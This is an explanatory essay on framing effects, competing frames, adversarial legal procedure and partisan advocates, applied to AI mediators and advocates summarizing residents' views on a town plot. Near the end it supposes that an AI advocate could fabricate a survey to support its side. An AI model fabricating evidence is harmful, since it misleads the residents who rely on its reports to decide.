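Druckman (2001) gives examples of two kinds of framing effect. An *equivalency* effect comes from different wordings of the same facts. For example, people may choose differently between policies against a disease depending on whether a text describes the results as lives saved or lives lost. An *emphasis* effect comes from texts that bring up different considerations, as when one presents a Ku Klux Klan rally as a free speech issue and another presents it as a public safety issue.

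The disease example comes from an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They described an outbreak expected to kill 600 people and asked participants to choose between two programs, one with a certain result and one a gamble with the same average result. When they described the certain program as saving 200 people, 72 percent of participants chose it. When they said that 400 people would die under it, 22 percent chose it.

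Part of that gap comes from what each description leaves out. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) found that such omissions explain some of the effect but not all of it. DeKay repeated the work in 2026 with 1,697 people, and the effect persisted even when the descriptions were complete. A mediator could therefore report every fact correctly and still influence the choice through its wording.

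Generated rewordings can also affect what people believe. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) collected 2,400 judgments of factual claims presented in several versions, including an emotional one and one that appealed to prestige. The version affected how often people accepted false claims, but had no reliable effect for true ones. This effect appeared only among people familiar with the topic. The versions are not strictly equivalent, because an appeal to prestige adds something to the claim.

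A mediator's summary can produce an equivalency effect by reporting either that five of nine residents support housing or that four of nine oppose it. But most of the mediator's framing power comes from emphasis, because it has to pick a few considerations out of nine opinions and put one first. Emphasis is also harder for a reader to correct. Someone told that five residents support housing can work out that four do not, but a reader of a summary about rents has no way to know from it that there is an old pump house on the plot.

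### When both frames arrive together

Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley ran the best-known emphasis experiment in 1997. They showed people one of two news reports about a planned Klan rally, one emphasizing free speech and the other public safety. People who saw the free speech report were more willing to allow the rally. A 2014 replication added questions to identify participants who weren't paying attention. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) explains that such participants can make a framing effect look smaller than it is.

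Each participant in the 1997 experiment saw only one frame. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault thought this was a poor model of politics, because in politics the other side usually responds. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), they asked survey respondents about a rally by an extremist group and about government spending on the poor. Some respondents heard one argument, some heard the opposing argument, and some heard both.

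When respondents heard only one frame, 85 percent would allow the rally if the question stressed free speech, compared with 45 percent if it stressed public safety. When they heard both arguments, the frames largely canceled out, and their answers followed their own political values more closely. Sniderman and Theriault took this as evidence that competition between frames helps people find the side that fits their principles.

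But free speech and public safety are both good arguments, so the rally experiment could not show what happens when one side has a weak argument. Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied this in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They tested adults and students on two issues, a proposal to manage urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally.

The researchers had to establish which frames were strong before running the experiment, since otherwise "strong" would only mean "the one that won". In pretests, they looked at which considerations came to people's minds and how persuasive people found different arguments. For a proposal to manage urban growth, the strong frames were protecting open space (in favor) and economic costs (against). The weak frames were building a sense of community (in favor) and voters' lack of competence to design such rules (against).

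Chong and Druckman then varied which frames people read and how often. The pattern of results was as follows, with examples from the urban growth issue:

| What people read | Example | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|
| One strong frame | Open space | Moved toward the frame |
| One weak frame, even if repeated | Community | Little or no movement |
| Two opposed strong frames | Open space against economic costs | The frames roughly canceled |
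| A strong frame against a weak one | Open space against voter competence | The strong frame prevailed |
| A strong frame against a repeated weak one | Open space once, voter competence twice | The strong frame still prevailed |

Competition between frames changed their influence but did not eliminate it. A frame's quality mattered more than how often people encountered it, and a weak frame sometimes moved opinion away from the side it supported, possibly because the bad argument discredited that side. An advocate with a poor case may therefore harm its faction more than if it had stayed silent.

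### Why repetition does not rescue a weak frame

Chong and Druckman describe an opinion as a weighted sum of considerations:

opinion = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

Here *v* is how strongly a consideration counts for or against the proposal, and *w* is the weight the person gives it. The weights add up to 1, and an emphasis frame works by changing them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone rates the rally +3 on free speech and −3 on public safety. With equal weights, the person's opinion is 0. A free speech frame changes the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, which gives an opinion of 1.2. A safety frame reverses the weights and gives −1.2. If the person reads both, the weights return to 0.5 each and the opinion to 0.

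Now suppose the opponents of the rally argue instead that it would hurt the town's reputation. This also counts −3, but the person thinks it barely relevant and gives it a weight of 0.1, taken equally from the other two. When this argument competes with the free speech frame, the weights are 0.65 for speech, 0.25 for safety and 0.1 for reputation, so the opinion is still 0.9. Repeating the reputation argument makes it easier to remember but no more relevant, since the person has already considered it and decided that it deserves a weight of 0.1.

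People weigh relevance this way when they have a reason to think about what they read, such as seeing two arguments conflict. Someone who reads carelessly might be more easily swayed by repetition.

The nine residents show a limitation of this idea of strength. Their average weight for heritage is about 1.7, compared with 2.8 for homes and 2.3 for green space, so a pretest would probably classify heritage as the weak frame. Yet it swung the two votes that decided the result. Average persuasiveness is a sensible measure when the outcome is average opinion, but a close vote depends on whether a frame persuades the people in the middle.

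### When one side is better equipped

Equally strong frames are hard to arrange outside an experiment. Chong and Wolinsky-Nahmias studied the real-world counterpart of the urban growth experiment, campaigns over growth and conservation ballot measures in Oregon, New Mexico and Arizona. They point out that the public may hear mainly one perspective in such campaigns. Even when both sides campaign, framing can shift opinion if one side has more resources and better organization.

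For AI advocates, the model is one of those resources. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than human experts, so a faction represented by a volunteer would be at a disadvantage against one with a good AI advocate. Giving both factions the same model would remove this difference, though one side might still have the weaker case.

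A frame's strength also depends on what readers know about its source. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this with 1,500 people who encountered a persuasive chatbot. Disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale. Merely labeling it as AI changed the effect by less than 0.1 points.

This creates a problem for designs that pair a mediator with an advocate. Suppose the mediator's summary puts the shortage of homes first, and an advocate openly working for the park replies. Readers will probably discount the reply because they know its purpose, but they have no such reason to discount the summary. They could adopt the mediator's frame even if the advocate's argument is just as good. If two advocates both disclosed their side, readers would at least discount them equally.

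### When the reply comes later

A rival summary might reach the residents a week after the first one. Chong and Druckman studied such delays in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), with experiments on urban growth and on the Patriot Act, the American anti-terrorism law. One Patriot Act frame stressed protection against terrorism, and the other stressed civil liberties.

Opposing frames again canceled each other out when people received them together. When the frames came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the first had faded. The same arguments could therefore produce quite different opinions depending on their timing.

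People who evaluated the arguments carefully as they read did the opposite and kept the opinion they had formed first. Chong and Druckman produced this behavior by asking participants to judge how each statement affected their support for the law, rather than to assess the statement's language. It also appeared among people with a strong general tendency to form opinions, which psychologists call a need to evaluate. Both groups probably kept their first opinion because they remembered it even after forgetting the arguments behind it.

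In *Counterframing Effects* (2013), Chong and Druckman looked more closely at frames that answer an earlier, successful one. These counterframes easily won back people whose attitudes were weak by the time they heard them, but people with strong attitudes resisted. Repetition matters more here than when people hear competing frames in a single sitting, because hearing a good argument several times before any answer comes can strengthen an opinion.

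A late reply is even weaker when people can choose what to read. Druckman, Jordan Fein and Thomas Leeper let participants in an experiment on health care policy select information for themselves. *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (2012) reports that the early frame then dominated and participants rejected later ones, an effect as large as that of repeating the first frame several times. A "read another view" link at the bottom of the first summary is therefore a poor substitute for showing both views.

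Late replies can still have an effect. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued for their own side of an issue against an AI partner on the other side softened their position. But they had to read the partner's arguments to answer them, whereas someone who has read one summary can skip the second.

The Habermas Machine probably leads people to form firm opinions early, because ranking drafts and criticizing the winner both require careful evaluation. If people saw a rival mediator's statement only after those steps, they would already have made up their minds. Keeping the members apart also removes a protection against framing that ordinary meetings have. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), Druckman and Kjersten Nelson found that conversations among people with conflicting perspectives eliminated the effect of a news article's frame, while conversations among people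 who shared a perspective did not.

A town that uses rival mediators should therefore hold back the first summary until the second is ready, print both on the same page, and vary which one residents see first. If it uses advocates, it should end the last round of replies before voting opens and keep every side's text visible on the ballot page. Paying for a third or fourth system that makes the same argument as the first would add very little.

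### What happens when an AI system relays the competing frames

No published experiment seems to have tested how people respond to rival AI-written summaries when the strength and timing of the frames vary. The closest follow-up to Chong and Druckman, *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), tests what AI systems do with competing frames when they pass them on. It used a version of the telephone game with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call to the model included the previous call's text and an instruction to share the important parts, for 100 steps.

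One of the starting texts was about allowing apartment buildings in areas zoned for single-family homes, and another about a university hosting a controversial speaker. Each text contained two strong and two weak frames. For the speaker, Ghafouri and Ferrara classed free speech and physical safety as strong because Chong and Druckman had found that over 70 percent of people mentioned such considerations unprompted. They also sent each frame through the chain alone. For every frame, they listed eight key ideas, such as "housing costs" and "working families" for affordability, and measured the share still present at the end of the chain.

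| Frame | Strength | Share surviving alone | Share surviving beside three other frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental benefits of apartments | Weak | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| University's reputation | Weak | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Free speech | Strong | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Physical safety | Strong | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Across both issues, strong frames in the combined texts kept 25 percent of their key ideas, and weak frames kept 14 percent. The model did not seem to favor a side, since frames for and against the proposals survived about equally well. When the frames appeared alone, strong frames had a small advantage on the apartment issue and none on the speaker issue.

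The claim that competition hurts weak frames more than strong ones is less secure than the table suggests. When Ghafouri and Ferrara tested it across all eight frames, the difference between strong and weak frames was not statistically significant, although several individual drops were very large. They also used an AI judge to check the strength of their rewritten frames, whereas Chong and Druckman had asked people. A town would not pass a summary through 100 models, as the experiment did, but the gap between strong and weak frames was already clear by step 20.

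In another of their studies, the starting text gave three perspectives on data practices, covering benefits, risks and trust. On average, fewer than one survived. Every text acknowledged trade-offs at the start, but only 59 percent did at the end. The disagreement had become an orderly explanation of the topic, with little argument for any side. Across the studies, human readers rated the relayed texts as more credible and polished than the originals, but less balanced.

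This is a reason not to put an AI summarizer between the competitors and the residents. Suppose an advocate for the park devotes one paragraph of a long brief to the pump house, and a mediator then condenses all the briefs into a page. That paragraph makes the kind of minor but valid point that a model drops when it keeps only what looks important. Even though the advocates had competed, the mediator would still decide which frames the residents saw.

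### What canceling leaves untouched

When two frames cancel in an experiment, average opinion ends up close to that of people who read neither, but many people may still have changed their minds. If one housing supporter switches to the park and one park supporter switches to housing, the vote is still 5 to 4. Both residents may have good reasons for switching, or both may have misread something, and the average is the same either way.

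The opinions people start with aren't necessarily right either, because people in a control group have already absorbed the frames their newspapers and neighbors use. Sniderman and Theriault found more than a return to those starting opinions, since their respondents' answers fitted their values better after they had heard both sides. But people can vote in line with their values and still be wrong about the facts. If neither summary mentions that the soil is contaminated, the residents may vote for a plan that the town cannot afford.

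Two opposed frames can also leave out a third. If summaries about homes and green space cancel each other out perfectly, the residents vote as they would have with no summary, and heritage never comes up. Showing the summaries side by side may make the omission harder to notice, because two summaries that disagree seem to cover the whole dispute.

A right of reply helps here only if it lets people change the subject. *The potentials of heresthetic and rhetoric in an open framing situation* (Plesz) compared replies that stay on the original issue with heresthetic replies, which change the subject, in a survey experiment with 2,000 people in Hungary. The effect of each kind depended on how the choice was structured. *The opportunities and constraints of successful heresthetical strategies* (Plesz and Körösényi, 2024) tested frames for the war in Ukraine on 1,000 people and found that a frame's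 success depended heavily on which dimension of the issue people were judging.

An organizer therefore cannot know in advance which kind of reply a dispute needs. A seemingly fair rule that limits replies to points already raised would allow the plan to turn the pump house into flats only if somebody had already mentioned the building. If the first two summaries covered only homes and green space, the rule would stop anyone from bringing up the pump house.

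## What do courts and arbitration show about adversarial presentation?

Courts have long had rules about who may present a case, who may answer it and when. In *adversarial* procedure, the parties gather the evidence and present it to a judge or jury that mostly listens. In *inquisitorial* procedure, a neutral official does most of the gathering and presenting. *Conceptions of the Trial in Inquisitorial and Adversarial Procedure* (Hodgson, 2006) describes the English trial as a regulated debate between the parties, and the French trial as part of a single state inquiry centered on the pretrial investigation.

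AI advocates do the job of the lawyers in an adversarial trial. A single AI mediator is closer to an inquisitorial judge, except that the judge also decides the case, while the mediator reports to residents who vote.

Inquisitorial and adversarial trials question witnesses differently. *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (Damaska, 1975) describes an inquisitorial judge who starts with a file summarizing what each witness knows. The judge lets the witness tell the story and then asks most of the questions, and the lawyers add a few at the end. In an adversarial trial, each side calls its own witnesses, often after rehearsing with them, and the other side cross-examines them.

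A judge who has read the file has usually formed a theory of the case and may be more receptive to answers that fit it. An AI mediator could have a similar problem if it settles on a summary about rents before it reaches the half sentence about the pump house. Judges and jurors in adversarial systems can keep an open mind for longer, but they hear only what at least one side wants to bring up.

Damaska considers the rehearsals more damaging, because a witness may fill gaps in memory with whatever suits the lawyer and later sincerely remember it. In an experiment that Neil Vidmar and Nancy Laird published in 1983, people who had watched the same incident described it more favorably to whichever side had called them as a witness. An AI advocate that interviews its own faction before writing a brief could similarly shape the views of residents whose opinions were vague.

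### Does hearing two speakers reduce bias?

In the early 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and the graduate student Allan Lind began testing the claims lawyers make for the adversarial system. Their first study, *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972), tested whether the system counteracts a judge's expectation that the defendant is guilty.

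College students acted as judges in a case about a tavern fight, in which a man had responded to an assault with force. They heard 50 short statements of fact, 25 suggesting lawful self-defense and 25 suggesting the opposite. Half the students had first heard about other cases in which such conduct was mostly unlawful, so they expected guilt. One person then read all 50 statements to some of the students, while for the others a "prosecutor" read the 25 damaging statements and a "defense counsel" read the rest.

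Among students with no implanted expectation, the number of speakers did not significantly affect the verdicts. Among those who expected guilt, significantly more found the defendant guilty when one person read everything. The gap was widest partway through, when the students had heard only the facts against him.

In a 1977 review of the book that collected these experiments, Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what they hear from a partisan but trust a single presenter to be balanced. They also note that the side that spoke last had more influence, as often happens when competing frames arrive at different times.

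Damaska accepts these results but denies that they compare the two legal systems. An inquisitorial judge asks questions, whereas the students in both conditions only listened to facts that the researchers had already sorted into two groups. The students also had no reason to doubt any statement, so what they heard was closer to closing arguments than to evidence. Nobody had established whether the defendant was guilty, so the students who followed their bias may have been right. Damaska thinks the experiment shows only that, in close cases, two people summing up established facts counteract an expectation of guilt better than one person does.

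These are serious objections to using the experiment in a debate about courts, but they make it more relevant to AI mediators. Residents who read a mediator's summary are also passive and also receive facts that somebody else has selected and sorted. The experiment suggests that if most of them already expect the park to win, dividing the same material between two openly partial authors might make them less likely to vote based on that expectation. It doesn't show that they would vote better, and it didn't test the effect of omissions, because both groups of students heard the same 50 facts.

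*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), by Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues, came closer than earlier work to testing which procedure uncovers the truth. It found that inquisitorial questioning did better when only one party knew the damaging fact, while adversarial questioning did better when the opponent had a clue to it. In the case of the plot, an advocate for the park would need some hint that the pump house exists before it could press the housing side about demolition.

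Thibaut and Walker also found that students in the United States, England, France and Germany preferred adversarial procedure when given a choice, although French and German courts don't use it. People taking part in a simulated dispute were more satisfied when there were two lawyers instead of one, when the lawyer was on their side, and when they had chosen the lawyer themselves. For people who just watched, only the number of lawyers made a difference. Diamond and Zeisel doubt that college students can represent the public here, and they argue that the two systems differed more in the laboratory than they do in reality, since European lawyers also oppose each other and confident American judges also step in.

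### Advocates with bad facts search harder

Both speakers in the 1972 experiment received their facts. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested what happens when advocates have to find the facts themselves. The researchers asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a similar case. The students bought facts with points they had a reason to save, and each fact cost more than the one before, to reflect how real investigations get harder as they go on. After five chances to buy, they chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

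Half the students were *client-centered*. They represented one party and believed they would earn more if it won. The rest were *court-centered*. They were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The researchers also controlled the facts each student found, so that 25, 50 or 75 percent of them favored the student's side.

Client-centered students searched harder than court-centered students only when the facts looked bad. When at least half of the facts they found were favorable, the two groups bought similar numbers. When 25 percent were favorable, client-centered students bought an average of 24.5 facts against a court-centered opponent and 27.5 against another client-centered student. Court-centered students in the same positions bought 19.0 and 21.5.

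Client-centered students then passed on almost nothing that hurt their own side, while court-centered students passed on facts in about the proportions they had found. The researchers combined the students into pairs to see what mix of facts would reach the judge:

| Who presents | Mix reaching the judge if the facts found were 50–50 | Mix reaching the judge if they were 25–75 |
|---|---|---|
| Two court-centered lawyers | 50–50 | 25–75 |
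| One client-centered lawyer (first number) and one court-centered | 60–40 | 33–67 |
| Two client-centered lawyers | 50–50 | 36–64 |

Having two advocates therefore helped whichever side had the weaker evidence. Lind and colleagues think this may protect against an unlucky sample. Suppose the first documents anyone finds about the plot favor housing three to one, but only because rent complaints are easy to find. A park advocate who keeps searching will correct the error. But if the evidence as a whole favors housing three to one, the same searching makes the park's case look stronger than it is. The residents cannot tell from the briefs which has happened.

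The experiment gives little support to the idea that advocates bring out all the facts. Between 18 and 20 different facts reached the judge under every arrangement. Each condition had only 8 to 10 students, and no judge gave a verdict, so the results describe what the judge would hear, not whether the decision would improve.

The middle row of the table is the relevant one for a town that adds one advocate to a neutral mediator. The side with the only advocate gained whatever the starting balance was. When the facts favored that side 75–25, the judge would have heard 88–12. Advocates were also more selective when they faced no opposing advocate. On an index where 1 means reporting only favorable facts, they averaged about 0.95 when paired with a court-centered lawyer and 0.85 when paired with another advocate.

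Lind and colleagues suspect that advocates who faced a rival were so eager to win that they misread some unfavorable facts as favorable. Diamond and Zeisel's simpler explanation is that advocates admit awkward facts when they expect the other side to raise them anyway. Emons and Fluet reach a similar result in *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, using a theoretical model where misrepresenting evidence is costly. Each party distorts the evidence less when both testify than when it testifies alone.

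Diamond and Zeisel also doubt that real lawyers work hardest on their weakest cases. An overloaded public defender might settle the hopeless case and spend the time on a better one. An AI advocate has no other clients competing for its time, but it has a computing budget. If the town gives both advocates the same fixed budget, which seems fair, the side with the worse early evidence can't do the extra searching that produced the correction in the experiment.

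### Why two partisans can be cheaper than one neutral investigator

Economists have a different argument for advocates, based on incentives to search for evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider a decision maker who cannot observe how hard an investigator works and can base pay only on the resulting decision. A single investigator may then have no reason to look for evidence on both sides.

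Suppose the town's archive may contain one decisive document in favor of housing and another in favor of the park. Searching for each one costs £100 and succeeds half the time. If only one document turns up, the council follows it. If both or neither turn up, the council leaves the plot as it is.

The council first hires one neutral investigator and promises a bonus if the search leads to a decision to build or to plant. Searching for one document gives a 50 percent chance of the bonus. Searching for both gives the same chance, because the investigator earns the bonus only by finding one document without the other, which happens a quarter of the time for the housing document and a quarter for the park document. The investigator therefore gains nothing from the second £100 of work, and has a reason to stop after finding one document, because finding the other would cancel it out.

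No other bonus based on the decision solves this. A larger bonus for one side makes the investigator search only for that side's document, and a bonus for leaving the plot alone rewards an investigator who doesn't search at all.

Now suppose the council hires one advocate for housing and one for the park, and pays each only if its side wins. Each advocate wins when it finds its document and the other doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time if both search. Searching takes £100 of work, so a bonus slightly above £400 makes it worthwhile for each advocate. The council gets both searches for an expected total of about £200, which is what the work costs.

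The argument depends on the restriction on pay. If the council could pay the neutral investigator £200 or slightly more for each document found, the investigator would search for both. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that pay for information as well as for decisions, and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

The argument could apply to an AI mediator, even though such a mediator does not need a bonus to read a second archive. A mediator that aims for endorsement, like the Habermas Machine, could be in a similar position to the neutral investigator, because a consideration that divides the group lowers its score. An advocate for heritage would have the opposite incentive.

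In other models, adversarial and inquisitorial procedures have different advantages. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* concludes that hearing both parties is better than having the arbitrator investigate, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. Kobayashi and Froeb's *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000) finds that neither regime is better in general. In their model, the parties know more than a neutral investigator, but the court hears only the most favorable evidence from each. The investigator reports the average of a smaller but balanced sample. Demougin and Deffains's *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* points out that the parties' wealth limits what they can investigate, which can produce large inequalities.

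### Choosing between two slanted interpretations

Search is only part of the problem, since two mediators can read the same nine opinions and still disagree about what they mean. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models this kind of disagreement in a court where all the evidence is already available. The plaintiff and the defendant each offer an interpretation of it, and the court must choose one of the two.

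In their example, the parties dispute damages on a scale from 0 to 1, and there are two pieces of evidence, at 0.2 and 0.5. An interpretation is a probability distribution that could have produced this evidence. Its mean is the amount of damages the party claims, and its spread represents how loosely the evidence reflects the true amount. The *likelihood* of an interpretation, *L*, measures how probable the evidence would be if that interpretation were correct. The interpretation with the highest likelihood puts damages at 0.349.

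A perfect court would always pick the interpretation with the higher likelihood, so both parties would offer the most likely one. If the plaintiff claimed damages of more than 0.349, the defendant could offer a slightly better supported interpretation with lower damages and be certain to win. The plaintiff could likewise win with a higher figure if the defendant claimed less.

A real court makes mistakes, so Froeb and colleagues assume that it picks the plaintiff's interpretation with probability

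*L*ₚ^*λ* / (*L*ₚ^*λ* + *L*_d^*λ*).

*λ* measures how well the court can tell the two likelihoods apart. At *λ* = 0, the court picks either party with equal probability, and both parties make the most extreme claim possible. As *λ* grows, the court's accuracy approaches perfection. At intermediate values, each party accepts a lower chance of winning in exchange for a better result if it wins.

| With *λ* = 1 | Plaintiff | Defendant |
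|---|---|---|
| Damages claimed | 0.507 | 0.253 |
| Distance from the best interpretation | 0.158 | 0.096 |
| Likelihood of the interpretation | 1.40 | 1.86 |
| Chance of winning | 43% | 57% |

The average award is 0.43 × 0.507 + 0.57 × 0.253, or about 0.362, which is slightly above 0.349. The court's errors therefore favor the plaintiff, whose interpretation is the more extreme and less likely of the two.

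The plaintiff has more room to exaggerate upward than the defendant has to exaggerate downward, because the evidence is near the bottom of the scale. The plaintiff's distribution also has about twice the variance of the defendant's. In effect, the plaintiff argues that the evidence is too unreliable to rule out a high figure. If most of the nine opinions favor housing, an advocate for the park could similarly argue that they prove very little because people wrote them in five minutes.

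The bias disappears as the court gets better at comparing likelihoods, and as the amount of evidence grows, because an exaggerated interpretation then fits noticeably worse. In the example, it also disappears if the evidence averages 0.5, because there is then equal room to stretch it in both directions. The parties still exaggerate, but their exaggerations cancel out on average.

For a group that decides only once, the average award matters less than the variation between awards. The bias in the example is only 0.013, but the court never awards the average of 0.362. It awards either 0.507 or 0.253, both much further from 0.349. Froeb and colleagues note that a court could avoid this variation by awarding the weighted average of the two claims. A group can do that when dividing a budget, as in the charity experiments, but not when making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to build a park.

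The model gives a reason to help residents compare rival summaries, as well as trying to make each one more neutral. A town could link every sentence of a summary to the opinions behind it, which would make it easier to see where the summary exaggerates them.

### How quickly advocates believe their own side

Lawyers must also advise clients on their chances of winning, and they are not good at separating this advice from advocacy. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested how quickly the role affects their judgment. Over six semesters, 391 students at two leading American law schools took part in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. In groups of three, one student argued for the government, one for the defendant, and one acted as the judge. In most semesters, the students learned their roles in class, read for 15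 to 30 minutes, and argued for 10.

The students then predicted how the real Supreme Court would decide. Half of those who had argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with 20 percent of those who had argued for the defendant and 40 percent of the judges. Since Spamann assigned the roles at random, the gap of 30 percentage points between the two sides' advocates (95 percent interval, 19 to 41) must come from the role. Students who had received their roles five days earlier, in the first semester, showed about the same gap.

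In the last two semesters, half the students saw a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer the question as neutral observers. The gap was 26 points among students who saw the reminder in class and 31 points among those who didn't. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect.

More demanding exercises may work better. Spamann cites a 1997 study by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which the bias disappeared after people wrote down the weaknesses of their own case. But when Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) had Swedish judges give reasons for and against in a mock case, they found only a small improvement among the 239 professional judges and none among the 372 lay judges.

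An organizer therefore shouldn't ask an advocate how strong its side's case is. If the advocate is an AI, the organizer can easily ask a fresh copy of the model that has no assigned side and no record of the argument. Bias is harder to remove from the people who work with the advocate. A volunteer who spends an evening briefing the park's advocate and checking its drafts has worked on one side's case at least as much as Spamann's students did, and may come away more confident that the park deserves to win.

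### Arbitrators that the parties choose

In arbitration, the parties take their dispute to private decision makers instead of a court. Many international cases go to a panel of three arbitrators. Each side appoints one, and either the two sides agree on a chair or an outside institution names one. All three normally have a duty to be impartial, so the two party-appointed arbitrators are a precedent for rival mediators nominated by opposing factions.

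The duty doesn't fully work. Albert Jan van den Berg examined about 150 investment cases in *Dissenting Opinions by Party-Appointed Arbitrators in Investment Arbitration* (2011) and found 34 dissents, nearly all by the arbitrator whom the losing side had appointed. This must be partly because parties appoint people who already agree with them. But Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev found in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2017) that the appointment itself matters. They gave arbitration professionals the same hypothetical case and randomly varied who had appointed them, and the professionals tended to favor their appointer.

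Expert witnesses have a similar problem, which psychologists call *adversarial allegiance*. As *Empirical Test of Adversarial Allegiance* (2024) explains, lawyers' opinions can influence experts before they begin their analysis, without the experts noticing. If the town lets factions nominate mediators, it should write one set of instructions for every mediator and leave out who nominated whom. This would remove the influence of the briefing, but each faction could still nominate a model that already leaned its way.

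### Do final offers converge?

In *final-offer arbitration*, each side submits a proposal, and the arbitrator must choose one without changing it. Major League Baseball uses this method for salary disputes. The rule should discourage extreme demands, since an unreasonable offer is likely to lose.

In theory, both parties can end up making the same offer. The economist Vincent Crawford showed this in 1979, and Froeb and colleagues compare their perfect court to his result. The result requires both parties to know what the arbitrator considers fair. Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill showed in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (1983) that when the parties are unsure, their offers generally stay apart.

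Suppose a player and a team agree on the range of salaries that the arbitrator might privately consider fair, and the arbitrator will choose whichever offer is closer to that private figure. Call the team's offer *a* and the player's offer *b*. If the player asks for $1 more, the player gains $1 in the half of cases where the player wins. But the midpoint between the offers also rises by 50 cents, so the player loses a few cases that were close, and each of those costs *b* − *a*. Let *f* be the probability density of the arbitrator's figure at its median. The gain and the loss balance when

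1/2 = (*b* − *a*) × *f* / 2, or *b* − *a* = 1/*f*.

If the arbitrator's figure follows a normal distribution, the gap between the offers is about 2.5 standard deviations, so it approaches zero only as the uncertainty about that figure does. With a standard deviation of $100,000, the offers end up about $250,000 apart.

Real offers also stay apart, and one side's can be closer to the middle than the other's. Orley Ashenfelter and David Bloom studied pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* (1984). The unions won about two thirds of the final-offer cases, which Ashenfelter and Bloom attribute to the unions making more cautious offers rather than to biased arbitrators. A faction whose AI advocate wins most of the votes may likewise have asked for less.

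This precedent fits advocates that submit rival plans better than it fits rival mediators. A player wants a higher salary, so he has something to gain by holding out. A mediator that serves the whole group has no stake in a more extreme proposal. If its developer cares only about how often residents select it, it has every reason to aim for the middle. It can also predict the middle more accurately than a baseball player can, because it has read all nine opinions.

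## When does competition among biased advisers inform the listener?

In one family of economic models, biased advisers can withhold facts but not falsify them, and a listener then makes a decision that affects all of the advisers. Lawyers are in a similar position, since they may keep quiet about an awkward document but risk their careers if they forge one. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the common belief that competition among such advisers brings out all the relevant information. They found that it can, if the listener can verify what the advisers reveal and the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

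Suppose a survey shows whether the ground under the plot is firm or soft, and soft ground makes housing a bad choice. The housing advocate and the park advocate both have the survey. The housing advocate gains by publishing it if the ground is firm, and the park advocate gains by publishing it if the ground is soft. One of them always has a reason to reveal what the other would hide, so the residents can learn the result even if they know nothing about soil and suspect neither side.

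A single advocate can be enough when the listener is well informed and thinks strategically. A resident who knows that the housing advocate has a survey can treat its silence as a sign of soft ground, so hiding the survey achieves nothing. Less sophisticated or less informed listeners can't draw this inference, and Milgrom and Roberts found that competition doesn't generally make up for that unless the advisers' interests conflict enough. For example, neither advocate has a reason to mention contamination that affects both plans equally, and residents who don't know that a soil report exists won't notice that it is missing.

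The result also depends on advisers being honest about the facts they disclose. Vaccari (2023) points out that it holds only if advisers would lose more than they gain by misreporting, which is often not the case. An AI advocate can invent a survey in seconds, so a town would have to insist on the original documents. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that if even honest disclosure takes money or effort, each adviser may reveal less because others are revealing something, and adding advisers can leave the listener worse off.

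### When more advisers reveal more

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) examines when competition helps regardless of what the advisers want. It begins with a case where competition does harm. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20 percent chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if the chance is above 50 percent. Each company can let patients find out whether its own drug works for them, or reveal nothing. The table gives the share of patients who buy from each company, with company A first.

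| | B reveals nothing | B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A reveals nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| A reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does, because patients who learn that one drug fails will try the other. Both therefore stay silent, and each sells to 25 percent of patients. If they had colluded, each could have sold to 34 percent, and patients would have learned more.

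If each company can also publish the facts about its rival's drug, full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica call the general condition *Blackwell-connected*. It holds if each adviser, whatever the others reveal, can alone produce any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for collusion never to reveal more than competition, whatever the advisers' preferences. If collusion did reveal more, at least one adviser would prefer that outcome and could produce it alone.

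For the plot, this is a reason to give every advocate the complete file, including the other side's surveys. The file can leave out the residents' private opinions, because an advocate could use them to work out how to split the majority.

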